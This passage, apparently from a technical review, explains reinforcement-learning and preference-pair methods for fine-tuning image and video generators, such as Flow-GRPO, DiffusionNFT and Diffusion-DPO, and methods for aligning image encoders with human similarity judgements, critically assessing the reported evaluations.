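Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, adapted GRPO to flow-matching generators by adding randomness back to the sampler. In their notation, $t=1$ is pure noise and $t=0$ is the finished image, so $t$ falls during generation and each change $\Delta t$ is negative. The network's output $v_\theta$ is the direction from image to noise. Each step becomes

$$x_{t+\Delta t} = x_t + \left[v_\theta + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t+(1-t)v_\theta\big)\right]\Delta t + \sigma_t\sqrt{|\Delta t|}\;\epsilon$$

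Without the terms containing $\sigma_t$, this is the ordinary sampler. The last term adds fresh noise $\epsilon$, and the middle term compensates by removing some extra old noise, which the network estimates as $x_t+(1-t)v_\theta$. With small enough steps, the images at every noise level have the same overall distribution as before. Each step is now a random draw from a bell curve, so its probability is easy to compute.

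Liu and colleagues set the amount of added noise with a single number, and 0.7 worked well. At 0.1, the images in a group varied too little and learning was slow. With far too much noise, image quality fell so low that every image received zero reward and training failed.

Flow-GRPO also saves time by generating images with 10 denoising steps during training instead of the usual 40. This made training more than four times as fast without lowering the final reward. The colours shift and fine detail blurs, but all the images in a group have the same flaws, so their ranking is still informative.

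Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium in three experiments, with 24 images per group. Each experiment used a different reward: GenEval's automatic checks, the spelling of text in the image, or PickScore. They ran each experiment with and without a penalty for diverging from the base model. The table also gives DeQA, an automatic rating of image quality, which was 4.07 for the base model.

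| Reward used in training | Base model | Fine-tuned, with penalty | DeQA with penalty | DeQA without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval checks | 0.63 | 0.95 | 4.01 | 2.77 |
| Text accuracy | 0.59 | 0.92 | 4.06 | 3.66 |
| PickScore | 21.72 | 23.31 | 4.22 | 4.16 |

The GenEval gain is large, but GenEval was both the reward and the test. The test prompts were new but came from the same templates as the training prompts. The model also improved on tasks further from its training data. On 20 kinds of object absent from training, its GenEval score rose from 0.64 to 0.90. After training on groups of two to four objects, its score for drawing five or six rose from 0.13 to 0.48, so its counting had improved but was still unreliable.

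No people judged these images. Liu and colleagues call the PickScore experiment "human preference alignment", but PickScore was both the training reward and the main evaluation metric, so a higher score is evidence that the optimisation worked. Judging counting and spelling depends less on taste, but the gains there don't show which images people would choose overall.

### DanceGRPO

Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *DanceGRPO*, published the same basic idea in the same month and applied it to video as well as images. Their four base models were Stable Diffusion 1.4, the flow-matching generator FLUX.1-dev, and the video generators HunyuanVideo and SkyReels-I2V. They trained on more than 10,000 prompts with 12 images per prompt.

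DanceGRPO differs from Flow-GRPO in several details. It starts all the images in a group from the same noise, so they differ only in the noise added later. Xue and colleagues found that separate starting noise made video training unstable and led to reward hacking. To save computation, each update uses a random 60% of the denoising steps. With several reward models, DanceGRPO calculates relative scores for each one separately and then adds them, so a reward model with a wide range of scores doesn't dominate the total.

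Combining rewards made a clear difference on FLUX. CLIP score, which measures how well an image fits its prompt, served as the additional reward.

| Model | HPS v2.1 | CLIP score | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, base model | 0.304 | 0.405 | 0.659 |
| Trained on HPS v2.1 | 0.372 | 0.376 | 0.561 |
| Trained on HPS v2.1 and CLIP score | 0.343 | 0.427 | 0.687 |

Training only on the preference model HPS v2.1 raised the images' scores on it but made them look "oily" and match their prompts less faithfully. Adding CLIP score to the reward reduced the gain on HPS v2.1 but made the images more faithful than the base model's. Training on HPS v2.1 alone doesn't always reduce faithfulness, as it raised Stable Diffusion 1.4's GenEval score from 0.421 to 0.521. A weak base model probably has more to gain from almost any training that favours clean, recognisable objects.

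Xue and colleagues also compared methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using their own implementations. The HPS v2.1 score rose from 0.239 to 0.365 with DanceGRPO, 0.357 with ReFL and 0.297 with DDPO. DanceGRPO's small lead over ReFL suggests that the main advantage of group comparison is the range of rewards it can use. It works with rewards that have no gradient, and it could learn from a version of HPS v2.1 that returned only 1 or 0, depending on whether the score passed a threshold.

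The largest advertised gain is 181%, for HunyuanVideo, whose average score from a reward model for motion quality in video rose from 1.37 to 3.85. Percentages like this mean little, because adding 10 to every score would shrink the gain to 22% without changing how the reward model ranks videos.

DanceGRPO includes a human test in which artists compared outputs from before and after training, on 240 prompts for FLUX, 200 for HunyuanVideo and 200 prompts with reference images for SkyReels-I2V. The developers wrote the prompts or chose them in-house. Xue and colleagues report that the artists "consistently prefer" the fine-tuned outputs, but they show the percentages only in a chart.

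The artists' votes are better evidence than a reward score, but the account leaves out how many artists took part, how many votes each item received, which fine-tuned version of FLUX the artists saw and whether they knew which model made each output. The artists were probably outside evaluators, since Wu and colleagues' contractors had no specialised art training. But professional artists may want different things from an image than most users do.

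### Whether the penalty is needed

These teams disagree about whether to use the penalty that DPOK introduced. Black and colleagues left it out of DDPO, citing earlier work suggesting that it may achieve no more than stopping training early would. Xue and colleagues also dropped it because they saw little difference in performance without it.

Liu and colleagues tested the early-stopping explanation and found evidence against it. With a well-chosen penalty, Flow-GRPO took longer to train but reached almost the same reward as without one, and image quality stayed close to the base model's. Stopping early would have kept the quality but given up some of the reward.

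The disagreement may come from what each team measured. When Liu and colleagues trained on PickScore without the penalty, automatic quality scores stayed high, but the images converged on one style, and different starting noise gave nearly identical pictures. Xue and colleagues' own examples show the same tendency after training without a penalty. "Little difference in performance" is therefore weak evidence that the penalty is unnecessary, unless the measurements included variety.

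### DiffusionNFT

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, removed the step-by-step decisions altogether. Their method learns from finished images in the way that ordinary flow-matching training does. What changes is the loss, which pulls the generator towards good images and pushes it away from bad ones. Each round works as follows:

1. A slowly changing copy of the generator, $v_{\text{old}}$, makes a group of images for each prompt.
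2. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each image's reward, divides by a scaling factor, limits the result to between −1 and 1, and converts it to a number $r$ between 0 and 1. An average image gets 0.5.
3. It mixes random noise into each finished image to get $x_t$. The correct direction $v$ is the noise minus the image.
4. It updates the generator $v_\theta$ to reduce the loss.
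5. It moves $v_{\text{old}}$ part of the way towards $v_\theta$.

The loss is

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[r\,\lVert v_\theta^+ - v\rVert^2 + (1-r)\,\lVert v_\theta^- - v\rVert^2\right]$$

with

$$v_\theta^+ = (1-\beta)\,v_{\text{old}} + \beta\, v_\theta, \qquad v_\theta^- = (1+\beta)\,v_{\text{old}} - \beta\, v_\theta$$

Zheng and colleagues call $v_\theta^+$ and $v_\theta^-$ implicit because the program calculates them from the old and new predictions, and the network doesn't output them directly. For example, when $\beta=1$, $v_\theta^+$ is the new prediction and $v_\theta^-$ is its mirror image on the other side of the old prediction. For a good image, the loss moves the new prediction toward the correct direction. For a bad image, it moves the mirror image toward that direction, which moves the new prediction the opposite way.

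For a single image, setting the derivative to zero gives the best new prediction:

$$v_\theta = v_{\text{old}} + \frac{2r-1}{\beta}\,(v - v_{\text{old}})$$

In the earlier example of four images scored 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, using the standard deviation of the scores as the scaling factor gives $r$ values of 0, 0.28, 0.72 and 1. With $\beta=1$, the multipliers $2r-1$ are −1, −0.45, 0.45 and 1, which are the relative scores from the group comparison, cut off at −1 and 1. A smaller $\beta$ makes every step larger, which speeds up learning but makes it less stable. In practice, the network has to average over many images that could have produced the same noisy point.

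Zheng and colleagues found that rewards collapsed almost at once when the generator was not also trained away from bad images. This fits Xu and colleagues' earlier result that repeated training on only the best images made a generator steadily worse. The copy of the generator that makes the images also has to change gradually, because replacing it after every round gave fast early progress and then a collapse.

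DiffusionNFT has practical advantages over Flow-GRPO. It can make its training images with any sampler, including the ordinary deterministic one, and it stores only the finished images instead of every sampling step. It also doesn't need guidance, which requires the network to make predictions with and without the prompt.

In direct comparisons on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, DiffusionNFT was between 3 and 25 times as fast as Flow-GRPO. DiffusionNFT raised the model's GenEval score from 0.24 to 0.98 within about 1,000 rounds, while Flow-GRPO reached 0.95 after more than 5,000. The base model scores 0.24 without guidance, but it is normally used with guidance and then scores 0.63, so the practical gain is 0.35.

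Zheng and colleagues also trained one model on five rewards, including GenEval, text accuracy and PickScore. It scored 0.94 on GenEval and 0.91 on text accuracy, close to the scores of Flow-GRPO models trained for each task alone. The Flow-GRPO model trained on PickScore scored 0.54 on GenEval, below the base model with guidance. Xue and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained FLUX only on HPS v2.1.

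Scores also rose on three reward models not used in training. The ImageReward score, for example, rose from 0.85 for the base model with guidance to 1.49 for the trained model. This makes it less likely that the generator had merely exploited flaws in one reward model, but reward models trained on similar human ratings can share errors.

The main experiments on DiffusionNFT include no human evaluation. The best human evidence for the method comes from Ban and colleagues, who built their fine-tuning recipe on it and entered the resulting models in Arena's blind public votes.

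### Later variants

Newer work mostly tries to reduce the computation these methods need or to extend them to other generators. *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* groups denoising steps into chunks instead of treating each one separately. *OP-GRPO* (2026) reuses images from earlier versions of the generator and corrects for the difference from the current version with the same kind of probability ratio as DDPO. *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) adapts DiffusionNFT's positive and negative predictions to generators that estimate an average direction over a longer stretch of the path.

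*A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another method, FPO, which keeps the ratio but estimates it from the ordinary flow-matching loss. This avoids calculating the probability of an image, the difficulty that led Black and colleagues to divide denoising into separate decisions.

### Preference training in released generators

Companies that build image and video generators helped develop several of these methods. Xue and several colleagues work at ByteDance, which makes the Seedream image generators, and Flow-GRPO and DiffusionNFT have co-authors at Kuaishou and NVIDIA. Flow-GRPO also uses a measure of text accuracy from the Seedream 2.0 technical report. But a company's research paper doesn't show which method the company used to train its products, or whose preferences it trained them on.

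Xue and colleagues write that in early 2025, production models mostly relied on ReFL and on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a generator on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They say this was because earlier policy-gradient methods became unstable at large scale. They put the limit at fewer than 100 prompts, which is a little low, since Black and colleagues had trained on 398 and Fan and colleagues on 183. Those prompts were mostly short and simple, though, and a commercial generator has to handle far more variety. When Xue and colleagues applied DDPO's objective to a flow-matching model, training failed every time.

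## Fine-tuning directly on preference pairs

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, a method for language models that needs no separate reward model. Wallace, Dang and colleagues adapted it to images later that year in *Diffusion Model Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization*. Most later pairwise methods for images build on their version, Diffusion-DPO.

### How the reward model drops out

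DPO has the same goal as the reinforcement learning methods that penalise distance from the base model. As a formula, the ideal solution to that trade-off is

$$p^*(x \mid c) = \frac{1}{Z(c)}\; p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)\; e^{r(c,x)/\beta}$$

The rescaling factor $Z(c)$ is a sum over every image the model could make for the prompt, so nobody can compute it. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows how DPO gets around this. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the two models:

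$$r(c,x) = \beta \ln\frac{p^*(x \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)} + \beta \ln Z(c)$$

An image's reward therefore depends on how much likelier the ideal model is to make it than the base model. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the gap between two rewards, and both images in a pair have the same prompt, so $Z(c)$ cancels. Putting the model in training, $p_\theta$, in place of the ideal one gives a gap that a program can calculate for a language model:

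$$\Delta = \beta\left[\ln\frac{p_\theta(x_w \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_w \mid c)} - \ln\frac{p_\theta(x_l \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_l \mid c)}\right], \qquad L = \ln\left(1+e^{-\Delta}\right)$$

Here $x_w$ is the preferred output and $x_l$ the rejected one. The loss is the same as the one used to train a reward model, except that $\Delta$ replaces the difference between two scores. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and the trained model is twice as likely as the base model to make the preferred image and half as likely to make the rejected one. Then $\Delta = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$, which corresponds to an 80% chance that a person prefers $x_w$ to $x_l$. Researchers call the logarithm of the ratio between the trained and base models' probabilities, multiplied by $\beta$, the implicit reward.

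### From probabilities to denoising errors

Computing an image's probability under a diffusion model is impractical, so Diffusion-DPO replaces the logarithm of the ratio with a comparison of denoising errors. *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (Wang, Ermon and colleagues, 2026) explains that this works because the denoising loss comes from a bound on the image's probability. If a model denoises an image better than the base model does, it has probably made that image more likely.

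For each pair, the program adds random noise to both images at a randomly chosen step. The network in training and a frozen copy of the base model, called the reference model, each estimate the noise in both images. The improvement on an image is the frozen copy's squared error minus the trained network's:

$$s(x) = \lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t)\rVert^2 - \lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\rVert^2$$

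The loss becomes

$$L = \ln\left(1+e^{-\frac{\beta}{2}\left[s(x_w)-s(x_l)\right]}\right)$$

The two networks' errors differ very little, so $\beta$ has to be large, commonly 5,000. The invented numbers below show one update with that value, starting when the trained network is still identical to the frozen copy.

| | Preferred image | Rejected image |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen copy's error | 0.1000 | 0.1200 |
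| Trained network's error before the update | 0.1000 | 0.1200 |
| Trained network's error after the update | 0.0998 | 0.1202 |
| Improvement after the update | 0.0002 | −0.0002 |

Before the update, both improvements are zero, so the predicted chance that people choose the preferred image is 50% and the loss is 0.69. The update lowers the error on the preferred image and raises it on the rejected one, creating a gap in improvement of 0.0004. Multiplying this gap by 2,500 gives 1, so the predicted chance rises to 73% and the loss falls to 0.31. The gradient is scaled by one minus the predicted chance, so this pair's weight falls from 0.50 to 0.27.

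However, the loss depends only on the gap. Errors of 0.1002 and 0.1206 would also give a loss of 0.31, even though the network would then be worse than the base model at denoising both images. Training can therefore reduce the loss by increasing the error on the rejected image more than the error on the preferred one.

Diffusion-DPO takes little compute because it generates no images during training. But it also trains without feedback on the fine-tuned model's own images, which may have faults that appear in none of the existing preference pairs.

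Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned SDXL on the second version of Pick-a-Pic, whose users compared images made for their own prompts. *SAIL* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the dataset has 851,293 pairs and 58,960 distinct prompts once ties are removed. Evaluators in Wallace and colleagues' study preferred the fine-tuned SDXL to the original.

Later papers mostly compare their results with Diffusion-DPO's reward-model scores, which He et al. measured on 500 Pick-a-Pic prompts. Diffusion-DPO raised SDXL's PickScore from 22.13 to 22.59 and its ImageReward score from 0.69 to 0.93, while a separate aesthetic score barely changed. On the scale PickScore was trained on, a gap of 0.46 corresponds to a win rate of about 61%. But PickScore and Diffusion-DPO both learned from Pick-a-Pic users, so the rise in ImageReward is better evidence that the gain extends to other people's tastes.

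### Learning from likes and dislikes

Preference pairs are slow to collect, but many websites already record whether people like individual images. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues, 2024) introduces Diffusion-KTO, which is designed to learn from one label per image.

The method borrows from Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further gain or loss matters less. Let $v$ be an image's implicit reward at one denoising step. The reference point $Q$ is an estimate of how far the model has moved from the base model on unrelated images, and is never below zero. Training maximises

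$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(v-Q)}} \;\text{ for a liked image}, \qquad \frac{1}{1+e^{-(Q-v)}} \;\text{ for a disliked one.}$$

This curve is flat at both ends. A liked image with a value 4 below the reference point has a push of only about 0.02, compared with 0.25 at the reference point. In Diffusion-DPO, a pair that the model gets wrong by the same margin has a push of 0.98, close to the maximum of 1. Diffusion-KTO therefore gives little weight to labels that strongly contradict the model, which helps if the labels are mistakes but may also discard unusual tastes.

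For their experiment, Li and colleagues derived likes and dislikes from the Pick-a-Pic pairs, counting an image as liked if it had won at least one comparison and as disliked otherwise. This gave 237,530 liked and 690,538 disliked images. Someone who picks the better of two poor images hasn't necessarily liked either, so the results don't show how well the method would work with actual likes from a website.

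For the human test, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 and recruited judges on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The judges saw a prompt with two images and chose the image they preferred. They didn't know which methods had made the images, which appeared in random left–right order. The 100 prompts came from the HPS v2 benchmark, 25 for each of four styles.

| Diffusion-KTO compared with | Judges preferred Diffusion-KTO |
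|---|---|
| Base model | 75% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred images | 72% |
| Diffusion-DPO, as released by its developers | 69% |

The judges were almost certainly outside evaluators, because the training labels came from Pick-a-Pic's users. The study collected 300 responses. If that means 100 for each comparison, each image pair received one vote, and the 69% has a margin of error of about 9 points. Diffusion-KTO's lead over Diffusion-DPO is still clear, but its size is uncertain. It also varied by reward model. On Pick-a-Pic prompts, ImageReward scored Diffusion-KTO's image higher 78.4% of the time, but HPS v2 did so only 51.6% of the time.

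### Flow-DPO for video

Several of the researchers who later developed Flow-GRPO adapted Diffusion-DPO to a flow-matching video generator. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, began with 16,000 prompts and 12 video generators, which gave 108,000 videos and 182,000 pairs. Professional annotators chose a winner or declared a tie on three questions:

- **Visual quality:** whether individual frames are clear, detailed, plausible and attractive.
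- **Motion quality:** whether movement is smooth and physically natural, and whether there is enough of it.
- **Text alignment:** whether the subject, action, setting, style and camera movement match the prompt.

Three annotators judged each pair, and a reviewer settled disagreements. Liu and colleagues used these labels to train a reward model, VideoReward, then relabeled the generator's training pairs using the average of its three scores. In this experiment, Flow-DPO therefore learned from VideoReward's predictions of people's choices, though it can in principle learn from those choices directly.

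The loss compares errors in the predicted direction from video to noise instead of errors in the predicted noise. With $t=1$ as pure noise, the squared noise error equals $(1-t)^2$ times the squared direction error, so converting the noise-based loss directly multiplies $\beta$ by $(1-t)^2$. At $t=0.9$, only 1% of $\beta$ remains. Because $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the generator close to the base model, the generator can move away from it almost freely at the noisiest steps. Liu and colleagues dropped the factor and kept $\beta$ constant.

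The table shows how often VideoReward scored the fine-tuned model's video above the base model's, on prompts from a public collection called VideoGen-Eval.

| Training method | Visual quality | Motion quality | Text alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on preferred videos | 61.3% | 76.1% | 46.4% |
| Flow-DPO with the $(1-t)^2$ factor | 88.4% | 91.2% | 28.1% |
| Flow-DPO with constant $\beta$ | 91.0% | 81.0% | 68.3% |

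VideoReward's scores were used both to pick the winners for training and to evaluate these results, so the high percentages mainly show that the optimisation worked. The fall to 28.1% is more informative because it shows that the generator improved on two qualities while getting worse on the third, even though all three counted equally in the training labels.

Human annotators also compared the constant-$\beta$ version with the base model on VideoGen-Eval prompts. Two annotators reviewed each sample, and a third settled disagreements. Liu and colleagues report that the results confirmed the improvement, but they give the percentages only in a chart. They don't say whether these annotators had also labelled training videos or knew which model had made each video they were comparing.

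Over-training is still a danger with DPO, even though its loss has no separate reward model. Liu and colleagues found that too much Flow-DPO training badly damaged the videos even as some scores improved. To limit this, they trained small adapters instead of all the weights. *Step-Video-T2V Technical Report* (2025), which describes another flow-matching video model, reports better visual quality after DPO on human preferences. It also proposes bringing back a reward model, the component DPO was meant to avoid, which developers would periodically retrain on new human ratings as the generator changes.

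### Letting the reference model move

Most later attempts to improve pairwise training were evaluated with reward models rather than by people. The main exceptions are two 2026 methods that change which images the generator learns from.

Kang, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, argue that the frozen copy limits Diffusion-DPO. They found that the fine-tuned model stays close to the base model and so explores few alternatives. Their method replaces the frozen copy with the current model every 16 to 64 updates. In the worked example, replacing the copy after the update would reset both improvements to zero and the predicted chance to 50%, so the pair would again influence the model at full strength.

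Replacing the copy without limit made the denoising errors grow until image quality suffered. Kang and colleagues therefore stop replacing it once it has moved a set distance from the original base model. They also train more often on the early, noisiest steps, where the implicit reward identified the image people preferred less accurately.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, five reward models scored the new method higher than Diffusion-DPO in 67% to 70% of comparisons on average, depending on the prompt set. On SDXL, the figure was 61%. Checking these results with human raters matters more than usual, because moving further from the base model raises the risk of reward hacking.

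With the same reward models, the new method scored higher than ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred images in only 56% to 61% of comparisons on Stable Diffusion 1.5. By this measure, ordinary fine-tuning was a stronger baseline than Diffusion-DPO. Many of the preferred images may have come from better generators than Stable Diffusion 1.5, in which case training on them would help by itself.

Sun, Xia and colleagues, in *Generalizing Alignment Paradigm of Text-to-Image Generation with Preferences Through f-Divergence Minimization*, had already questioned how DPO measures distance from the base model. They were concerned that the usual Kullback–Leibler divergence reduces variety, because it tends to concentrate a model on a few highly rated outputs. They tried other divergences on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 400 prompts. Jensen–Shannon divergence, which treats the two models symmetrically, gave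 the best balance of prompt faithfulness, preference scores and variety, all again measured automatically.

### Learning from more than two images

Pick-a-Pic often contains many images for one prompt, but Diffusion-DPO uses them two at a time. Wang and colleagues argue that this wastes information, because training can lower the probability of a fairly good image that loses one comparison, even though it is better than most of the others.

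Their method, Diffusion LAIR, scores all the images for a prompt with PickScore and gives each a weight:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}} - \frac{1}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of images, and $\tau$ controls how much the weights favour the highest-scoring image. With $\tau=0.2$, scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 give weights of −0.22, −0.16, −0.01 and 0.39. Training moves each image's improvement over the base model towards a target proportional to its weight. This target is finite, whereas Diffusion-DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between two images grows.

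The method did well on automatic tests, raising Stable Diffusion 1.5's GenEval score from 42.4% to 51.4%, while Diffusion-DPO reached 43.3%. But the gain doesn't seem to come mainly from the ranking. The table gives average ImageReward scores on PartiPrompts for versions that received different amounts of information about each group.

| Training signal | ImageReward score |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.17 |
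| Diffusion-DPO | 0.35 |
| LAIR, complete order but equal gaps | 0.58 |
| LAIR, only which image scored highest | 0.78 |
| LAIR, actual scores | 0.81 |

Training on only the winner worked nearly as well as training on every score, and better than training on the complete order with equal gaps. In a smaller test on 100 prompts, limiting each group to two images lowered the ImageReward score only from 0.75 to 0.72. Most of the improvement over Diffusion-DPO therefore probably comes from the different loss and from replacing people's individual choices with PickScore's more consistent scores. No people judged the images, so it's unclear whether the more consistent scores lead to images people prefer.

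### Real photographs as winners

In most preference datasets, a winning image only has to be better than another generated image. *When Preference Labels Fall Short* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) shows winners from Pick-a-Pic with malformed details and unnatural colours. A generator trained on such pairs may learn these faults along with whatever made the images win.

Chen and colleagues used professional photographs as the winners instead. They made each loser by using a program to find the most eye-catching part of the photograph and an older version of Stable Diffusion to repaint that part, which usually made it worse. They kept the 512 pairs whose photographs had the highest PickScores. They first trained the generator to move towards the photographs and away from its own images, and then applied Diffusion-DPO to the pairs.

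On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, this raised the HPSv3 score from 10.03 to 12.77. Diffusion-DPO with all 851,000 Pick-a-Pic pairs reached 10.79 and lowered the DeQA quality rating from 4.09 to 3.96. That drop supports the concern about using preferred images generated by older models, at least when tuning a newer generator.

In a study with 18 participants and 60 prompts from HPD v2, participants preferred the new model to both comparison models. The percentages appear only in a chart. The method needed no new human ratings, but it used PickScore to select photographs, which brought in the preferences of Pick-a-Pic's users.

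Chen and colleagues also ran their two-stage method on generated images, using Stable Diffusion 1.5. Civitai is a website where people share and react to AI images.

| Source of the winning images | PickScore | HPSv3 | DeQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 20.65 | 5.98 | 3.70 |
| Professional photographs | 21.04 | 7.33 | 3.96 |
| Pick-a-Pic | 21.26 | 7.85 | 3.68 |
| Popular images on Civitai | 21.57 | 8.67 | 4.01 |

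The Civitai images gave better results than the photographs on all three measures. This weakens the case for using real images and suggests that choosing good winners matters more than whether they are real. PickScore and HPSv3 may give generated images higher scores because they were trained on ratings of such images, but HPSv3's training data also included high-quality photographs. The participants didn't compare models trained on different kinds of winner, so the human test can't show whether people would also prefer the results from the Civitai images.

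Bansal, Srivastava and Karande (2026), in *Seeing Through Preferences*, create losers in a similar way but start from generated images that people preferred. Their method, PrefLens, makes many slightly altered copies of each preferred image and uses reward models to select a varied set of them. One human choice then yields several close comparisons without further labelling. The starting dataset has only 7,459 human-labelled pairs, and Bansal and colleagues report that the added comparisons improve training when human labels are scarce. In part of their evaluation, three annotators ranked images from the base model, ordinary Diffusion-DPO and Diffusion-DPO with PrefLens, using 100 samples from each of three test sets.

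### Training with 6% of the human labels

He and colleagues took a different approach to reducing human work in SAIL, which has the generator label its own images. They drew 50,000 human-labelled pairs at random from Pick-a-Pic and trained the generator on them with Diffusion-DPO. Each later round works as follows:

1. The current generator makes eight images for each new prompt.
2. The program calculates each image's implicit reward from the denoising errors of the current and earlier models, averaged over ten random draws of noise and step.
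3. It takes the highest- and lowest-scoring images as a new preference pair.
4. It mixes the new pairs with some of the original human ones and trains the generator again.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, He and colleagues ran three rounds and compared the result with Diffusion-DPO trained on the full dataset.

| Model | Human-labelled pairs | PickScore | ImageReward score | HPS v2 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
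| Base model | 0 | 20.62 | −0.01 | 26.21 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 851,293 | 21.07 | 0.21 | 26.57 |
| SAIL before self-labelling | 50,000 | 20.80 | 0.07 | 26.38 |
| SAIL after three rounds | 50,000 | 21.00 | 0.23 | 26.75 |

The human pairs alone produced about 40% of Diffusion-DPO's gain in PickScore and ImageReward, and self-labelling added most or all of the rest. Without human pairs mixed in, the second round gave lower scores, and images made from different starting noise began to look alike.

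The generator's own labels add no new information about what people like. They apply what it learned from the first 50,000 pairs, including any mistakes, to new prompts. He and colleagues evaluated SAIL only with automatic scores, so they showed that it can match Diffusion-DPO's reward-model scores with far fewer human labels, but not that people like its images as much as Diffusion-DPO's.

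## Classifiers and image encoders trained on human judgements

People who give feedback on a classifier or an image encoder usually record which images they find similar, or which part of a picture lets them recognise what it shows. They rarely record which picture they like. The evidence therefore shows how well a model predicts human judgements, whereas win rates and arena scores show how often people prefer its output to another model's. For example, a retrained encoder predicts these judgements better if it places a lizard closer to a dog than to a fern, as most people would. Because labelled photographs have correct answers, researchers can also check whether human feedback makes a network more accurate.

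### Odd-one-out choices and ImageNet accuracy

Much of this research uses THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 nameable objects with millions of answers to the odd-one-out task. Some triplets are easy, such as a cat, a dog and a candelabra. People disagree about others, such as a knife, a table and a candelabra. To measure how much people agree, the psychologists who gathered the answers collected 25 responses for each of 1,000 triplets. They estimated from these that no model could match individual answers more than about 67% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

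A program can work out an encoder's answer without further training. It finds the two images whose lists of numbers are most similar and takes the third as the odd one out. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, did this for a wide range of networks and found almost no relation between accuracy on ImageNet and agreement with people (a correlation of 0.099). Network size and architecture made little difference, but the training data and objective mattered more. Networks trained on image–text pairs or on larger, more varied collections agreed with people better than those trained on ImageNet alone.

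The training loss helps explain this. It treats all wrong categories alike, so it does not reward a classifier for placing tabby cats nearer to other cats than to raccoons.

### Rearranging categories with a single matrix

The cheapest repair leaves the network alone and multiplies its output by a matrix $W$, fitted to people's choices. For a triplet of images $i$, $j$ and $k$, the probability that a person finds $i$ and $j$ the most similar pair is

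$$P(\{i,j\}) = \frac{e^{S_{ij}}}{e^{S_{ij}}+e^{S_{ik}}+e^{S_{jk}}}$$

where $S_{ij}$ is the similarity of the two images after the multiplication. Suppose a lizard and a frog have a similarity of 3, and each has a similarity of 1 with a fern. The formula then gives the fern a 79% chance of being the odd one out. Fitting adjusts $W$ to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

The THINGS triplets combine objects at random, so people mostly answer by broad category, such as animal, food or tool. Their answers contain little information about finer differences, such as those between two dog breeds, and a matrix fitted only to these answers can destroy the encoder's existing information about them. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues, 2023) measured this loss in CLIP by finding the nearest neighbour of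 each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images before and after the multiplication. With the naive matrix, only 12.2% of images kept the same nearest neighbour.

Their alternative, gLocal, fits $W$ by minimising

$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{global}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{local}} + \lambda\,\lVert W - mI\rVert^2$$

The global term is the loss on people's choices. The local term converts each ImageNet image's similarities to all the others into probabilities and penalises any change in them. The last term pulls $W$ towards a multiple of the identity matrix $I$, which would leave relative distances unchanged; $m$ is the mean of $W$'s diagonal entries. With gLocal, 76.3% of images kept their nearest neighbour. With the identity penalty but no local term, 73.7% did, so the penalty accounted for most of the preservation.

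The naive matrix made the encoders worse at learning new categories from a few examples and at spotting unusual images, while gLocal made them better at both. Their agreement with people was only slightly lower with gLocal than with the naive matrix. But a matrix can only stretch, shrink and recombine what an encoder already represents, which limits the method when the encoder starts out as a poor match for human judgements.

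### AligNet

Fine-tuning the whole network on people's choices works badly with THINGS because the millions of answers cover only 1,854 photographs. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) tried it on two encoders in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*. With almost every setting, the fine-tuned encoder was worse than the original at classifying ImageNet images from one example per category.

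Their own method, AligNet, uses people's choices to fit a teacher, then has the teacher label as many new triplets as training needs. *Nature* published the work in 2025. The procedure has four steps:

1. Fit a matrix to the output of SigLIP-So400m, a strong image–text encoder, using 4.7 million THINGS responses from 12,340 people. This raises the encoder's match with people's odd-one-out choices from 44.2% to 61.7%.
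2. Run the teacher on ImageNet's 1.28 million training images and group them into clusters of similar images.
3. Draw ten million triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another, and record the teacher's probabilities for the three possible answers.
4. Fine-tune another encoder, the student, to reproduce those probabilities, with a penalty for moving its weights away from their original values.

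The recorded probabilities are soft labels. A hard label for the lizard, frog and fern would be just "fern", while a soft label assigns 79% to the fern and divides the rest between the two animals. The student therefore also learns which triplets are ambiguous. To make the teacher's uncertainty realistic, Muttenthaler and colleagues first fitted a statistical model that estimates how divided people would be on each THINGS triplet, then trained the teacher to match those estimates instead of single answers. The training loss in both stages is a Kullback–Leibler divergence between two sets of three probabilities.

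None of the ten million ImageNet labels came from people. Human judgements affect the student only through the teacher's matrix, much as raters' preferences affect a model trained with a reward model.

### Testing AligNet on new human judgements

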